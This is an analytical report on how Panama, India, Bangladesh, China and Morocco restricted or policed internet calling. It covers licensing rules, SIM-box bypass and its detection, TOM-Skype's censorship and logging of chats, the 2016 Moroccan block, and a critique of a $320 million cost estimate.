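Only the court order can explain why the port blocking stopped when it did. On 25 November 2002 the monopoly still had 36 days left, and the price cuts that the regulator mentions came after the market opened.

After the monopoly ended, the regulator had little reason to fight for the order because Cable & Wireless no longer had an exclusive right to defend. Nineteen companies applied to provide telephone service as soon as the market opened in January 2003, and more than 100 had applied by April 2004, but only five had reached agreements to connect to Cable & Wireless's network and only two were offering a competing service. Companies still needed a concession, so unlicensed calls remained illegal.

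The government solved its tax problem separately, through the Asamblea Legislativa's *Ley No. 6* (2004). The law replaced the $1 charge with a tax of 12 per cent on the price of an international call, so the tax on a 50-cent call fell from a dollar to six cents. It covered ordinary calls and expressly included voice over IP, although the VON Coalition presented it as a tax on VoIP. The company that billed the customer had to collect the tax, so it did not apply to free calls between computers. The embassy thought the port order was now very unlikely to return, because VoIP companies owed tax like everyone else. The tax lapsed under a reform in 2005.

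The regulator also credits competition with lowering prices and so reducing interest in unlicensed services. This is plausible, since people used those services to save money, but the regulator gives no figures. The embassy reported that the cost of an international call had fallen by "between 200% and 400%", which is impossible, because a fall of 100 per cent would make the call free. The incumbent went to court over a VoIP service in 2005 and blocked others in 2006, which suggests that demand for such services had not disappeared.

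## India and Bangladesh: policing the link to the telephone network

Panama tried to stop internet calls inside the network, while India and Bangladesh concentrated on the gateway to the public telephone network. From 2002 India let people make calls between computers but barred internet providers from connecting calls to Indian telephone numbers. Bangladesh announced in 2004 that it would legalise internet calls, but for years it licensed no one to carry them. In 2026 it was still seizing thousands of SIM cards from illegal gateways.

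### India's first ban, 1995 to 2002

VSNL, a state-owned company with a monopoly on international calls, launched India's first internet service in 1995. At the time, the government did not allow any form of internet telephony, according to the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India's *Recommendations on Issues related to Internet Telephony* (2008). Private companies could become internet providers from November 1998, but only under a licence that excluded calls. The Department of Telecommunications' list of licences, *VPN Services*, still labels that agreement "Without Internet Telephony".

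A policy from the same year, quoted in a court document on the legal database Indian Kanoon, let people reach distant internet nodes at the price of a local call, but providers had to ensure that the facility "is not misused for telephone traffic". *India May Permit VOIP Despite DoT Resistance* (Pai, 1999) reported that providers also had to sign a promise not to let customers make calls. The ministry never said outright that calling was illegal for customers.

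VSNL also blocked several websites that promoted internet calls, including those of Net2Phone and VocalTec, which made the programs harder to download in India. A former ministry official told Pai that VSNL could not have proved a case against anyone selling calls, because its equipment could not distinguish voice from other data. By August 1999 VSNL had stopped blocking the sites, but the ban remained.

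The ministry opposed internet calls because it wanted a return on the voice network it had paid for. VSNL estimated its likely loss at $500 million a year or more, a figure repeated in *Where In The World Is VoIP Banned?* (Guevin, 2000), but it had every reason to pick a high number. Network companies told Guevin that calls from Indian computers to telephones were increasing despite the ban. By then the government had decided to end VSNL's monopoly two years early, in 2002, when it also legalised some internet calls. Panama's regulator also lost its reason to block calls when the incumbent's exclusive rights ran out.

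### Free software, closed gateways

In March 2002, the government accepted TRAI's advice to open the market, according to an official press release, *Government Accepts TRAI Recommendations on Opening Up of Internet Telephony* (Press Information Bureau, 2002). The Press Information Bureau published the detailed guidelines on 21 March, and they took effect on 1 April. They let internet providers offer calls between computers, from a computer in India to a telephone abroad, and between devices built for the SIP and H.323 standards. Telephone companies with an "access" licence, which lets them connect customers to the public network, got wider rights in 2006.

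| Type of call | Internet provider | Telephone company with an access licence |
|---|---|---|
| Computer to computer | Allowed from April 2002 | Allowed from March 2006 |
| Computer in India to telephone abroad | Allowed from April 2002 | Allowed from March 2006 |
| Computer in India to telephone in India | Barred | Allowed from March 2006 |
| Telephone to computer in India | Barred | Allowed from March 2006 |

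Under the rules, someone in Delhi could use an internet provider's service to ring a telephone in California but not one across the street. Frontline's *The Internet telephony alternative* (2002) described a man who looked forward to calling his son in California for as little as 3 rupees a minute, although no company had launched the service by late May. The son could not use such a provider to ring his father's telephone. The rules therefore left domestic calls with the telephone companies, and calls into India still had to pass through companies that paid for termination.

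In August 2007 the government extended the right to offer internet calls to every internet provider, and the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology later gave parliament much the same list of permitted calls. TRAI's *Recommendations on Regulatory framework for Internet Telephony* (2017) reproduces the licence conditions that accompanied the extension. They prohibited voice traffic to or from any telephone on the public network and barred providers from using ordinary telephone numbers. They also prohibited translating a telephone number into an internet address, so a provider could not give its customers a number that other people could dial.

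Telephone companies could sell everything in the table but hardly tried. According to TRAI, they did not want to take customers away from their own more profitable calls. In 2008 TRAI described the result as "complete market failure" and recommended letting internet providers connect to Indian numbers, but the government refused.

The telephone companies' case against the change was partly sound. A nationwide access licence had cost 16.58 billion rupees in 2008, and they argued that rivals who had not paid such a fee should not be able to sell the same service. But this justified charging internet providers a fee, which the telephone companies themselves suggested as an alternative, rather than keeping them out for good.

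The restriction also burdened businesses that were not trying to avoid call charges. Verizon (2016) told TRAI that international call centres in India had to run a separate telephone system for domestic calls or pay for equipment to keep the two kinds of traffic apart within one system. Employees could not ring an Indian number from a laptop, and a conference call could not combine people on the company's internal network with people on ordinary telephones. Verizon, which sold services to such companies, wanted the bar lifted. It did not estimate the total cost.

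Even the state-owned telephone company, BSNL, put a planned service on hold after the ministry decided that its fixed-line licence did not cover it. The service was meant to let customers use their fixed-line number over any internet connection in the world.

TRAI wrote in 2008 that the rules were encouraging a grey market. It cited press reports of companies that supplied foreign telephone numbers to people in India over broadband. An Indian customer with an American number could receive calls from the United States as if they were domestic calls. TRAI did not estimate how many people used these services.

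### The decisions of 2017 and 2018

By 2017 the main dispute was whether a telephone company could offer internet calls to customers using another company's internet connection. Some operators argued that their licences covered only calls on their own networks. One new company in Mumbai had a licence and a block of numbers, but other operators would not sign agreements to exchange its internet calls. They told TRAI that the ministry had not defined the service clearly enough.

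TRAI sided with the new company in October 2017. It concluded that internet telephony was "un-tethered" from the underlying network and asked the ministry to confirm this. The ministry did so on 19 June 2018, in a clarification quoted in TRAI's *Recommendations On Regulatory framework for Internet Telephony* (2018). In principle, a subscriber with poor mobile reception at home could then make and receive calls on the same number over another provider's Wi-Fi.

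The decision still did not let ordinary internet providers connect to Indian numbers. TRAI reasoned that they no longer needed a special exception, because the entry fee for a nationwide access licence had fallen to 150 million rupees, less than a hundredth of the 2008 price. A company could pay half of that to resell service on another operator's network.

TRAI also wanted to keep the charge on calls from abroad. Under its proposal, if an Indian subscriber travelled to London and rang Delhi over the internet, the operator would have to hand the call over at a licensed international gateway and pay the termination charge, as if it were an ordinary call from Britain. The operator would recognise such calls by the caller's internet address, which a subscriber could disguise by using a VPN with a server in India. An operator that could not route these calls through a licensed gateway could not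 offer the service to customers abroad.

The ministry accepted most of the other recommendations but sent back one that would have allowed internet calls on fixed-line numbers. TRAI had suggested that such numbers work only at the customer's premises. The ministry doubted that anyone could enforce this and wanted to keep the numbers for mobile use. TRAI replied that operators could tie the service to the customer's internet address, and repeated its advice.

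The ministry asked for a study of the effects of internet telephony, but TRAI answered in July 2018 that there was nothing to study yet because no telephone company had launched the service. Internet providers were carrying some calls of the permitted kinds, though. According to TelecomLead's *TRAI guidelines on Internet telephony business in India*, sixteen companies reported 258 million outgoing minutes in the first quarter of 2017.

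### Tying messaging apps to a SIM card

A call between two WhatsApp users never passes through a gateway, so India's interconnection rules do not affect it. But the app does depend on the telephone network for the mobile numbers that identify its accounts. On 28 November 2025, the Department of Telecommunications used that dependence to regulate such apps.

The Department of Telecommunications' directions covered WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, Snapchat and four Indian services, according to Press Information Bureau's *DOT's directions for SIM binding for prevention of misuse of telecommunication identifiers* (2025). Each app had to stop working unless the SIM card for the account's number was active and inside the phone. Web versions had to log users out at least every six hours, and users then needed the phone to log back in. The companies had 90 days to comply.

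The department's stated purpose was to stop fraud, not to protect telephone revenue. An account normally keeps working after its owner removes the SIM card, so a criminal abroad can call victims from an Indian number and pretend to be a police officer. The department put losses from cyber-fraud at more than 228 billion rupees in 2024. It did not say how much of that involved accounts used without the SIM card in the phone, the only losses the rule could prevent. A fraudster who keeps a working Indian SIM card in the phone can still call from anywhere, since the rule allows roaming.

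The department later extended the deadline to 31 December 2026 and replaced the six-hour limit with risk-based log-outs, according to Rediff's *Govt Extends SIM-Binding Deadline for WhatsApp, Telegram Till Dec 31* (2026). An industry group had questioned whether the department had the legal power to issue the rule, and a survey found that many people share phones or SIM cards.

The dispute was still open at the start of December 2026. WhatsApp, which has more than 500 million users in India, had privately resisted the rule, and the government told it to comply by the end of the month (Deccan Chronicle's *WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rules, Gets December 31 Ultimatum* (2026)). Kanchwala's *WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rule, Faces December 31 Deadline From Government* reports that the government rejected the company's offer to apply the rule only to high-risk users. If the rule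 takes effect, an operator that deactivates a SIM card will also disable the app account linked to it. The state would then have some control over who can use the apps without blocking any traffic.

### Bangladesh: legalisation without licences

Internet calls were already illegal in Bangladesh in 2000, when the incumbent telephone company complained that they were reducing its revenue. Biggs dates their extensive use to about 2002. In January 2004 the Bangladesh Telecommunication Regulatory Commission (BTRC) announced that it would legalise them and award licences.

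BTTB, the incumbent state telephone board, wanted a "common platform" first. All internet calls would pass through this system, so that the state could monitor them for security and check how much the licensed companies earned. The government agreed to open four areas, including Dhaka and Chittagong, once the platform was in place. But interest groups, which Biggs does not name, used political influence to slow the project, and BTTB had to redesign it. Companies that already carried illegal calls would have had an obvious motive to slow it, since the platform would have made their traffic visible.

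In October 2006 the BTRC tried to issue licences without the platform, but the High Court blocked it with a stay order. After that, nobody could get a licence to sell internet calls, though BTTB kept using the technology.

Biggs reports that VoIP nevertheless carried more than half of Bangladesh's overseas traffic at the start of 2009. The figure is uncertain because it comes without a method and illegal calls are hard to count when they look like local ones. It may also include some of BTTB's own traffic. Even a much lower share would mean that internet calls had reached the market despite the lack of licences, which had mostly prevented companies from carrying them legally and paying the state for the right to do so.

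In 2009 the BTRC's new chairman promised the licensed gateway companies a crackdown on illegal operators, while a parliamentary committee recommended legalising VoIP to raise more revenue. The BTRC also issued guidelines that year for licensing internet telephone companies. These companies could give customers ordinary numbers and connect domestic calls, but foreign calls still had to go through the licensed international gateways. People who wanted to deliver foreign calls more cheaply therefore still had a reason to avoid those gateways, and they usually did so with a SIM box.

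### How a SIM box works

A SIM box looks like a piece of office network equipment with a row of antennas. It does the work of many mobile phones at once. A typical call to Bangladesh through one goes as follows:

1. A man in London rings his sister's mobile in Chattogram. His operator sells the call to a wholesale carrier, which may resell it to another.
2. One of these carriers chooses an unusually cheap route and sends the call over the internet to a SIM box in Bangladesh.
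3. The box picks one of its SIM cards and uses it to dial the sister's number over the mobile network.
4. Her phone rings and shows an unfamiliar Bangladeshi number. The mobile operator charges the card for a local call.

Suppose delivering the call through a licensed gateway costs 3 cents a minute, and the owner of the SIM box charges 2 cents. The owner pays 1 cent for the local call and keeps 1 cent. The wholesale carrier saves 1 cent, which it may not pass on to the man in London, who probably does not know that his call took an illegal route. The licensed gateway gets nothing, and the government loses any share it takes of the official price. The mobile operator loses its part of the termination payment but still earns the price of a local call, so it has less reason than the government to look for the box.

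The box leaves traces that calls between two computers do not. The sister can see that the number on her screen is not her brother's. The operator's records show that the card makes calls all day to hundreds of different people, receives almost none, and seldom moves from one mobile mast to another. Many cards may share the same few device numbers, and someone had to buy the cards and keep them in credit. The equipment also needs a room, electricity and a good internet connection.

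### Detecting the boxes

Operators have long looked for these patterns in their call records. They also pay for test calls, in which a company calls its own numbers from abroad and checks which caller number appears. If a call from London shows a Bangladeshi mobile number, that number belongs to a SIM box. SIM box owners respond by rotating their cards, arranging incoming calls and limiting each card's use, so that the records look more like an ordinary person's.

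Reaves and colleagues (2015), in *Boxed Out*, tried analysing the sound of the call instead. Some packets get lost crossing the internet, and each loss leaves either a very short silence or a patch where the equipment has repeated the previous sound to hide the gap. The SIM box passes these flaws to the mobile network. A call from an ordinary mobile phone can also lose pieces on its way to the mast, but the mast can detect which pieces are missing and exclude them from the count of flaws.

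The researchers ran calls through a commercial SIM box and used software to detect the flaws. From 30 seconds of sound, it identified 87 per cent of the calls that had passed through the box, with no false alarms. Missing one call in eight would not matter much, because an operator could combine the results of several calls before cutting off a SIM card. But, as with the Skype tests, even a tiny rate of false alarms would flag many legitimate calls on a national network. The method also works less well when the box has a better internet connection, and it requires operators to analyse the sound of their customers' calls.

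Mobile operators in Bangladesh now seem able to detect and shut off many of the cards used in SIM boxes, but not to stop the boxes from operating. Banglalink, one of the country's four mobile operators, said in July 2026, while defending itself against a fine, that its own systems had found and deactivated most of its cards in the latest case before the regulator acted. Even if this is true, the owner of a box can replace deactivated cards, so someone has to find the building to put the box itself out of use. Some owners keep the cards and the radio equipment in separate places, linked over the internet, so a raid on the antennas may not recover the cards.

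### Seizures, penalties and the price gap

The July 2026 case began with two operations by the BTRC and the National Telecommunication Monitoring Centre in the districts of Cumilla and Chattogram. The BTRC linked 8,682 SIM cards to illegal foreign calls and fined the mobile operators 10,000 taka for each, a total of 86.8 million taka (about $710,000), according to Pham's *Bangladesh regulator fines operators over illegal VoIP SIM use*. The Daily Star's *BTRC fines four mobile operators Tk 8.68cr over illegal VoIP SIMs* gives the same totals.

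| Operator | SIM cards | Fine (million taka) |
|---|---|---|
| Robi Axiata | 5,935 | 59.35 |
| Banglalink | 1,882 | 18.82 |
| Teletalk (state-owned) | 681 | 6.81 |
| Grameenphone | 184 | 1.84 |

Robi's cards made up more than two thirds of the total. Two operations are too few to show whether Robi policed its customers less well than other carriers did, or whether the people behind these boxes had a good supply of its cards.

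The BTRC held that the operators had failed to take the precautions that their licences and earlier orders required. The operators disputed this. Grameenphone pointed out that it registers customers by biometric data and argued that customers who misuse their cards should answer for it. Registration gives investigators a name, but that person may have no connection with the box beyond having sold or lent someone a card. The authorities also filed cases in the places where they had seized the cards.

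Ethiopia threatened individuals with much heavier penalties. Its Telecom Fraud Offence Proclamation of 2012 sets three to eight years in prison, plus a fine of five times the estimated revenue, for anyone who provides telephone or fax services through the internet. A person who obtains such a service, even through negligence, faces three months to two years in prison and a fine of 2,500 to 20,000 birr. An ITU table that Verizon attached to its letter states that Ethiopia allowed VoIP for personal use but prohibited earning money from it. The law and the table are consistent if the user's offence is buying a call from an illegal seller, such as an internet cafe, rather than running a calling program at home. But customers still had to judge whether the seller was legal, and could go to prison if they were careless.

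Bangladesh's fine came to about $82 a card. At the hypothetical profit of 1 cent a minute, a card used for ten hours a day would earn $6 a day and match the fine in two weeks. The operator pays the fine, but the owner of the box loses the cards and equipment and may be jailed. These losses probably keep many people out of the business. Those still willing to take the risk then face less competition, and each foreign call is worth as much to them as it was to previous owners.

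Some of this traffic is now leaving the gateways altogether. *ওটিটি অ্যাপের আড়ালে রাজস্ব ফাঁকির নতুন কৌশল*, a July 2026 article in Bangla in Daily Naya Diganta, reports a shift from SIM boxes to apps such as WhatsApp, Imo and Viber, which the BTRC finds hard to control. For calls that still end at an ordinary number, the BTRC could weaken the SIM-box business by narrowing the price gap between foreign and local calls. This would also reduce the income that the licensed gateways exist to collect.

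## China: Skype through a licensed partner and removal from app stores

China, like India, let people call from one computer to another but reserved calls to telephone numbers for licensed carriers. Control over the supply of software mattered more in China than in the earlier cases. For years, people in China who tried to download Skype received a Chinese company's modified version, which censored and recorded some of their text messages. In 2017 app stores in China removed Skype, but copies that people had already installed kept working.

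### Calls to telephone numbers

China at first opposed VoIP, but by 2000 it was promoting it, Guevin reported, and foreign equipment makers were working with China Telecom, the main fixed-line company. The government still kept the business for its carriers. In February 2003 the telecommunications ministry classed internet telephony as a basic service that only six companies could sell to the public, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. Fang Meiqin of the consultancy BDA gave three reasons: nobody could guarantee call quality, the carriers had just spent heavily on their networks, and the government could not monitor internet calls. If Fang was right, the rule served from the start to protect the carriers' revenue and the government's ability to monitor calls.

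Many companies ignored the rule. Yu Hui of CBCOM, which resold the carriers' services, said more than 90 per cent of providers were illegal, though Yu had a reason to disparage cheaper rivals. The carriers also made the rule harder to enforce. China Telecom dominated the south and China Netcom the north, so each could gain from cheap internet calls in the other's territory.

In July 2005 the ministry let these two carriers test computer-to-telephone calls in four cities, including Shenzhen. In September local media reported that China Telecom had begun blocking Skype in Shenzhen. According to Softpedia's *China Telecom Wants To Block Skype*, Skype charged about 2.5 US cents a minute for calls to telephones in the main Western markets, while China Telecom charged close to $1. The article also repeated a Financial Times report that staff had instructions to tell customers that such calls were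 illegal because they would "destroy market order".

Accounts differ on what China Telecom blocked. The Irish Times' *China blocks free call service* describes a block on all of Skype, which the company planned to extend across the country, although the program still worked in Beijing and Shanghai. The Financial Times report and TMCnet, a trade site, mention only SkypeOut, the paid service for calling ordinary numbers. A block on SkypeOut alone seems more likely, because its calls competed directly with China Telecom's and used a fixed port that made them easy to block separately.

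No lasting national block seems to have followed, though an unnamed Chinese operator tested equipment for blocking Skype. Chinese users could still buy SkypeOut from Skype's foreign websites, but the sound was often poor and some calls failed. Local blocks continued for other reasons. After riots in north-western China in 2009, a VoIP company's service was blocked in the eastern province of Shandong. Its chief executive called the block "a political need", ITWeb reported.

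On 10 December 2010 the ministry announced a campaign against "illegal" internet telephony and gave the public a number to call with tips. The notice named no company, though many reports treated it as a ban on Skype. Dean and Fletcher (2011) pointed out in *Skype Banned in China* that the ministry hardly needed tips to find Skype, which operated openly. A vice-minister told a Beijing newspaper that only state-owned carriers could connect computers to telephones, but that calls between computers remained open to everyone (Radio Free Asia, *China Vows Net Phone Crackdown*). Another official said that the ministry had nothing against the technology and mainly wanted to stop fraud (TeleGeography, *Don't believe the hype*, 2011).

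The carriers hardly sold the service that the rule reserved for them. Kan Kaili, a director of a VoIP company, said in Associated Press' *China to go after Internet phone services* (2010) that they still offered it only as a trial in four cities, more than five years after the trials began. Hundreds of small companies served everyone else, and they could be hard to shut down. UUCall, a Chinese service that closed in October 2009, reopened four months later with a Hong Kong domain name.

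China kept the distinction between types of call. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Classification Catalogue of Telecommunications Services (Version 2015)* (2015) classes calls that use both the internet and the telephone network as a basic service, and international calls of this kind must pass through a state-approved gateway. The catalogue puts voice and video calls between users of an app in a different category, alongside instant messaging.

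### The modified version of Skype

Skype began working with TOM Online, a Chinese mobile internet company, in 2004. The two companies signed a *Co-Branding Agreement* (2005) on 22 August 2005. Two weeks later, at about the time of the Shenzhen block, they announced a joint venture in which TOM held 51 per cent and Skype 49 per cent. United Press International's *TOM Online, Skype form JV in China* (2005) quotes an executive praising Skype's technology and TOM's knowledge of the Chinese market.

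Anyone in China who tried to download Skype was sent to TOM's version, TOM-Skype, according to a conference summary by Jones (2011), in *USENIX Workshop on Free and Open Communications on the Internet (FOCI ’11)*. TOM-Skype ran on Skype's ordinary network, so its users could reach Skype users anywhere. Encryption protected their messages in transit, but the program at each end had to handle readable text, so a company that supplied the program could copy that text.

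By 2006 people knew that TOM-Skype censored text chats. Skype replied that the program discarded the forbidden messages without sending them anywhere. *Breaching Trust* (Villeneuve 2008) showed that this was false. When a user sent or received certain words, the program uploaded an encrypted record to one of TOM's servers. TOM had left eight of these servers and the decryption key open to the public, so Villeneuve could download and read the records.

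The logs for August and September 2008 held 1,045,800 messages. Villeneuve removed duplicates, which left 166,766 messages from 44,254 usernames. He then removed those with English obscenities and translated most of the rest by machine. Of the 96,499 translated messages, 15,156 contained "communist", 6,744 contained "Falun" (from Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement) and 2,363 contained "Taiwan independence". Together, these terms appeared in at most about a quarter of the translated messages. Some of the others contained only "123", "thank you" or a smiley. Villeneuve suspected that TOM was also recording particular users, but could not prove it or show that the government read the logs.

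Starting in August 2007, TOM also logged the time of each voice call, the caller's username and internet address, and the username or telephone number of the person called. The files Villeneuve described contained no recorded speech, but an investigator could have used them to work out who was in contact with whom.

Avoiding TOM-Skype gave only partial protection. A campaign that urged people to leave the Communist Party used Skype heavily and warned its supporters about the Chinese version. Many of the people the campaign contacted used that version anyway, so TOM's servers recorded messages from both sides. When someone using ordinary Skype sent a forbidden word to a TOM-Skype user, the log included the sender's username. eBay, which then owned Skype, responded to the findings by saying that TOM Online was the majority partner in the venture (CircleID, 2008).

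Villeneuve had noticed that some sensitive messages in the logs had received replies, which suggested that the program recorded them without hiding them. In *Three Researchers, Five Conjectures* (2011), Knockel, Crandall and Saia took several versions of the program apart and found a list of words that triggered this kind of recording. To decode the word lists in older versions, they redirected the program's requests to their own server, supplied altered lists and watched which words disappeared from the chat.

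The older versions came with a list of 108 banned words, which they then replaced with a downloaded list of 442. Version 5.1 also downloaded a second list of 158 terms. If a message contained one of these, the program still displayed it but reported it to TOM. Most of these terms referred to demolitions in Beijing, where residents had reportedly lost their homes to new construction, and five referred to a church that held illegal outdoor services.

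Because the program downloaded its lists, TOM could change what it censored without a software update. Knockel and colleagues saw the newest lists change substantially within three weeks. Some banned phrases named the exact places where protesters planned to meet. One version of the program sent no reports, and the reports from version 5.1 left out the username. By March 2013, when Microsoft owned Skype, the reports included usernames again, according to *Skype's Been Hijacked in China, and Microsoft Is O.K. With It* (2013). Microsoft replaced TOM with another Chinese partner later that year.

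### Removal from the app stores

Skype disappeared from Chinese app stores in October 2017. Almost a month later, *Skype Has Disappeared From App Stores in China* (Meyer, 2017) reported Apple's explanation. Apple said it had removed several VoIP apps from its Chinese store after the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, notified it that they did "not comply with local law". The apps remained in Apple's stores in other countries. Microsoft told the BBC that the removal was temporary, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Skype gets booted out of Apple’s App Store on Chinese orders*.

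Apple did not identify the law. Reuters' *Microsoft's Skype pulled from Apple, Android China app stores* (2017) linked that year's restrictions on apps to new requirements for companies to verify users' real names, store their data in China and give the authorities access to it. Protecting the carriers' income was probably no longer the main purpose, since these rules concern surveillance and the order came from the police ministry, not the telecommunications ministry that had issued the 2010 notice.

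Google's app store does not operate in China, so Android users there use stores run by Chinese companies. Reuters found that Skype was also missing from two of these, run by Tencent and Qihoo 360. Android lets people install an app from a file they find elsewhere, if they trust the file. iPhone users generally needed an Apple account registered in another country to download Skype.

People who already had Skype could keep using it, and companies could still download its business version (Martin, *Skype joins list of apps on China blacklist*, 2017). However, some customers could no longer pay for Skype's services through Apple (Computerworld, *Apple removes Skype from app store in China*, 2017). Removal from a store also becomes more damaging over time, because people who replace their phones have to reinstall their apps and those who keep old copies miss security updates.

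Apple had removed VPN apps from its Chinese store a few months earlier, which made it harder to get around network blocks. The authorities were using such blocks against WhatsApp in the same weeks.

People in China now make most of their internet calls on domestic apps, mainly Tencent's WeChat, which offers free voice and video calls between users. Calls to telephone numbers still go through the licensed carriers, and WhatsApp generally requires a VPN. Microsoft closed Skype worldwide in May 2025, so copies that were still working after the app's removal from stores stopped working too.

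### Why few people in China used Skype

Competition from domestic apps is the best explanation. In early 2006 Tencent's older messaging service, QQ, had 531.5 million accounts, while Skype's joint venture claimed 13 million registered users in China. The QQ figure overstates the number of people, since China had only 450 million internet users even at the end of 2010, but the gap is still very large. Most of the large messaging services in China already offered free calls between computers, which were Skype's main attraction.

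By June 2010 the joint venture had more than 88 million registered users, but only about 2 million of them connected in an average month. Anyone could download TOM-Skype and make free calls with it at the time. The app stores removed Skype seven years later, so the removal cannot explain the low usage. Network filtering explains little of it, because the known blocks were local and mostly affected paid calls.

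Regulation may still have held Skype back, because Skype could not freely sell calls to telephone numbers in China. Those calls were how it made money elsewhere, and they were one of the few services QQ did not offer everyone. Censorship probably mattered less to most users' choice, since QQ also had a list of banned words. Tencent benefited from the exclusion of foreign competitors such as Facebook, as Martin noted, so its later success is partly a result of network filtering.

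In the autumn of 2017, the authorities interfered with WhatsApp's traffic and had Skype removed from app stores, which provides the best comparison between filtering and control of distribution. The interference disrupted WhatsApp even for people who had already installed it, whereas the removal mainly kept out new Skype users and left existing ones unaffected. Monthly counts of Skype's Chinese users before and after October 2017 would show how many people the removal kept out, but no such counts seem to be public.

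Control of distribution had a much clearer effect on surveillance. TOM supplied the program, so it could read chats that Skype advertised as encrypted, whereas the Shenzhen block could stop calls but did not reveal their contents. Chinese internet addresses accounted for 95 per cent of the messages in TOM's logs. The surveillance worked only because most people accepted the version they were given. Many probably had no strong reason to look for another, since TOM-Skype made the same free calls and gave no sign that it was keeping records.

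## Morocco: the blocking of internet calls in 2016

For about ten months in 2016, Morocco's three telephone companies blocked voice calls made inside apps such as WhatsApp and Skype. Unlike India and China, Morocco blocked calls made entirely over the internet. The block ended before any court had ruled on it.

### Who blocked what

Maroc Telecom, the incumbent, had restricted the calling app Viber for a month in August 2014, according to a TeleGeography report republished by SAMENA Council (2016), an operators' trade body. All three operators began blocking calling apps in late 2015, according to the research company Oxford Business Group. On 5 January 2016 customers found that app calls no longer worked over 3G and 4G. The block covered Skype, Viber, WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger, among others, but people could still send messages in the same apps, so the operators needed a way to tell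 a call from a message within a single service.

Calls over Wi-Fi worked intermittently at first. Oxford Business Group reports that the block had reached fixed home connections by March. Psiphon, which makes a free program for getting around network blocks, wrote at about the same time that calls worked on Wi-Fi again. Both accounts can be right if the operators blocked home connections only briefly. Psiphon also reports that the operators lifted the mobile block after about a month and restored it on 26 February.

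It is not clear who decided to block the calls. Meditel, one of the operators, said it was the regulator, ANRT (Abisourour, 2016, *Moroccan Telecom Providers Block Use of Whatsapp, Viber and Skype*). An unnamed source told TeleGeography that the operators had decided together. ANRT did not publicly defend the block until 7 January. According to Moguldom, it said that free internet calls caused "losses for the telecoms national market" and that the operators' licences obliged them to suspend the calls.

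ANRT had tolerated internet calls for years. Fortune's *You Can Make Skype Calls in Morocco Again* (2016), a Reuters report, suggests that it reversed its position because call volumes had fallen, mainly for lucrative international calls. The state still owned a large share of Maroc Telecom, whose majority owner was Etisalat of the United Arab Emirates, another country that restricts calling apps. The third operator, Inwi, belonged to the royal family's holding company. Yet Inwi withdrew its sponsorship of a web awards ceremony in protest at ANRT's statement and said it gained nothing financially from the block (Clifford Chance's *African Telecoms Client Newsletter* (2016)).

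### A licence written for telephone companies

ANRT relied on a 1997 telecommunications law and an April 2004 decision by its head. Africanews reports that the decision allowed only licensed operators to sell internet telephony or carry its traffic for others.

The law fits calling apps badly. *Loi n° 24-96 relative à la poste et aux télécommunications* (1997), as published by the broadcasting authority HACA, defines a telephone service as the commercial carriage of live speech for the public over "switched" public networks, but WhatsApp did not charge for calls. The article on licences covers companies that build or run public networks using public land or radio spectrum, and WhatsApp ran no such network in Morocco. But the law also defines a network operator as anyone who runs a public network or supplies a telecommunications service to the public, which gave ANRT some support.

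The state awarded network licences by tender, so an app company could not get one just by applying. The winner had to carry emergency calls free of charge and contribute to universal service. Requiring this licence for app calls therefore effectively reserved those calls for the existing operators.

In *Morocco's ban on VoIP calls*, Laidi, a Casablanca lawyer, considers both readings defensible but concludes that, strictly speaking, the technical definition does not seem to cover VoIP. Critics also argued that ANRT had broken competition law by citing the operators' lost revenue, since a regulator should not shield companies from rivals. Laidi is less sure, because ANRT's job included protecting licence holders from unlicensed competitors.

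The penalty for setting up a network without a licence included up to two years in prison. Some commentators wondered whether it could apply to people who used a VPN to make calls. Laidi doubted this, since the drafters of the 1997 law had not meant it to govern internet services.

### How users responded

Many people turned to VPNs and similar programs. Psiphon reports that its use in Morocco tripled in the first week and peaked at 15 times the earlier level. The company says such tools made the block "nearly obsolete", but it was promoting one of them and gives no number of users. Even at the peak, its users could have been a small share of the 13 million mobile internet subscribers counted in Financial Afrik's *Blocage de la voix IP au Maroc* (2016).

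The blogger Amine Raghib called for a boycott of all three operators, asking customers to switch off their phones on 16 and 17 January as a warning. His video had more than 484,000 views by the time of the boycott, according to the citizen-media site Global Voices, and many people put their phones in airplane mode. One reader thought it would be more effective for everyone to move to a single operator and bankrupt the other two. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people took part or what the boycott cost the operators. Most customers used prepaid credit, so anyone who stayed off the phone that weekend could spend the same credit afterwards.

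The operators relaxed the block about three weeks later, which Psiphon credits to the protests and the circumvention tools. They restored it before the end of February and said jointly that free calls had a "negative impact" on their industry. By 10 March, more than 10,000 people had signed a petition to the head of government. Moroccans abroad, who used the apps to call home cheaply, protested too. Some posted photographs of their children holding letters to the king, according to SAMENA Council's *Morocco lifts ban on mobile internet voice calls* (2016).

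In March a customer sued ANRT in the eastern city of Oujda. ANRT's lawyers argued that only the three telephone companies could sue it, because only they had a contract with it. None of the companies showed any interest in suing. In mid-September the court ruled that it had no jurisdiction, and the case moved to Rabat. *Rabat Court to Hear Case Against ANRT VoIP Blockage* (Calcuttawala, 2016) gave 18 October as the expected hearing date. The case was still open when the ban ended, whereas Panama's Supreme Court had acted much faster.

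### The $320 million estimate

The best-known figure for the cost of the ban comes from the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, estimated the cost of 81 shutdowns in 19 countries and put Morocco's at $320,456,034. For a nationwide block on free apps, the formula is:

Cost = GDP × share of the year blocked × 0.0023 × (1 + 1.54)

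The Moroccan figure follows from it in four steps:

1. Morocco's GDP in 2014 was $110,009 million, according to the World Bank's *Gross domestic product 2014* (2016).
2. West counted 182 days of blocking. Multiplying GDP by 182/365 gives $54,854 million, the economy's output over that time.
3. West assumed that free apps account for 0.23 per cent of GDP, which makes the direct loss $126.2 million.
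4. West then added 1.54 times the direct loss for effects on the rest of the economy. That is another $194.3 million, for a total of $320.5 million.

The 0.23 per cent comes from American data. Brynjolfsson and Oh (2016), in *The Attention Economy*, estimated how much the value Americans got from free internet services grew each year between 2002 and 2011. They inferred that value from the time people spent online because GDP does not capture it. West treated the figure as a part of GDP that disappears when a government blocks an app. The total therefore does not measure lost GDP, although West presents it that way.

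The estimate also treats a partial block as a complete one. Brynjolfsson and Oh's figure covers free services including Google, Wikipedia, Facebook and YouTube. Moroccans could still use all of these, and lost only the calls inside some apps. If calls made up a tenth of the value of free services (an invented share), the same arithmetic would give $32 million. The estimate also ignores calls over VPNs or Wi-Fi and the weeks in February when mobile calls worked. It leaves out what the operators earned when people went back to paid calls.

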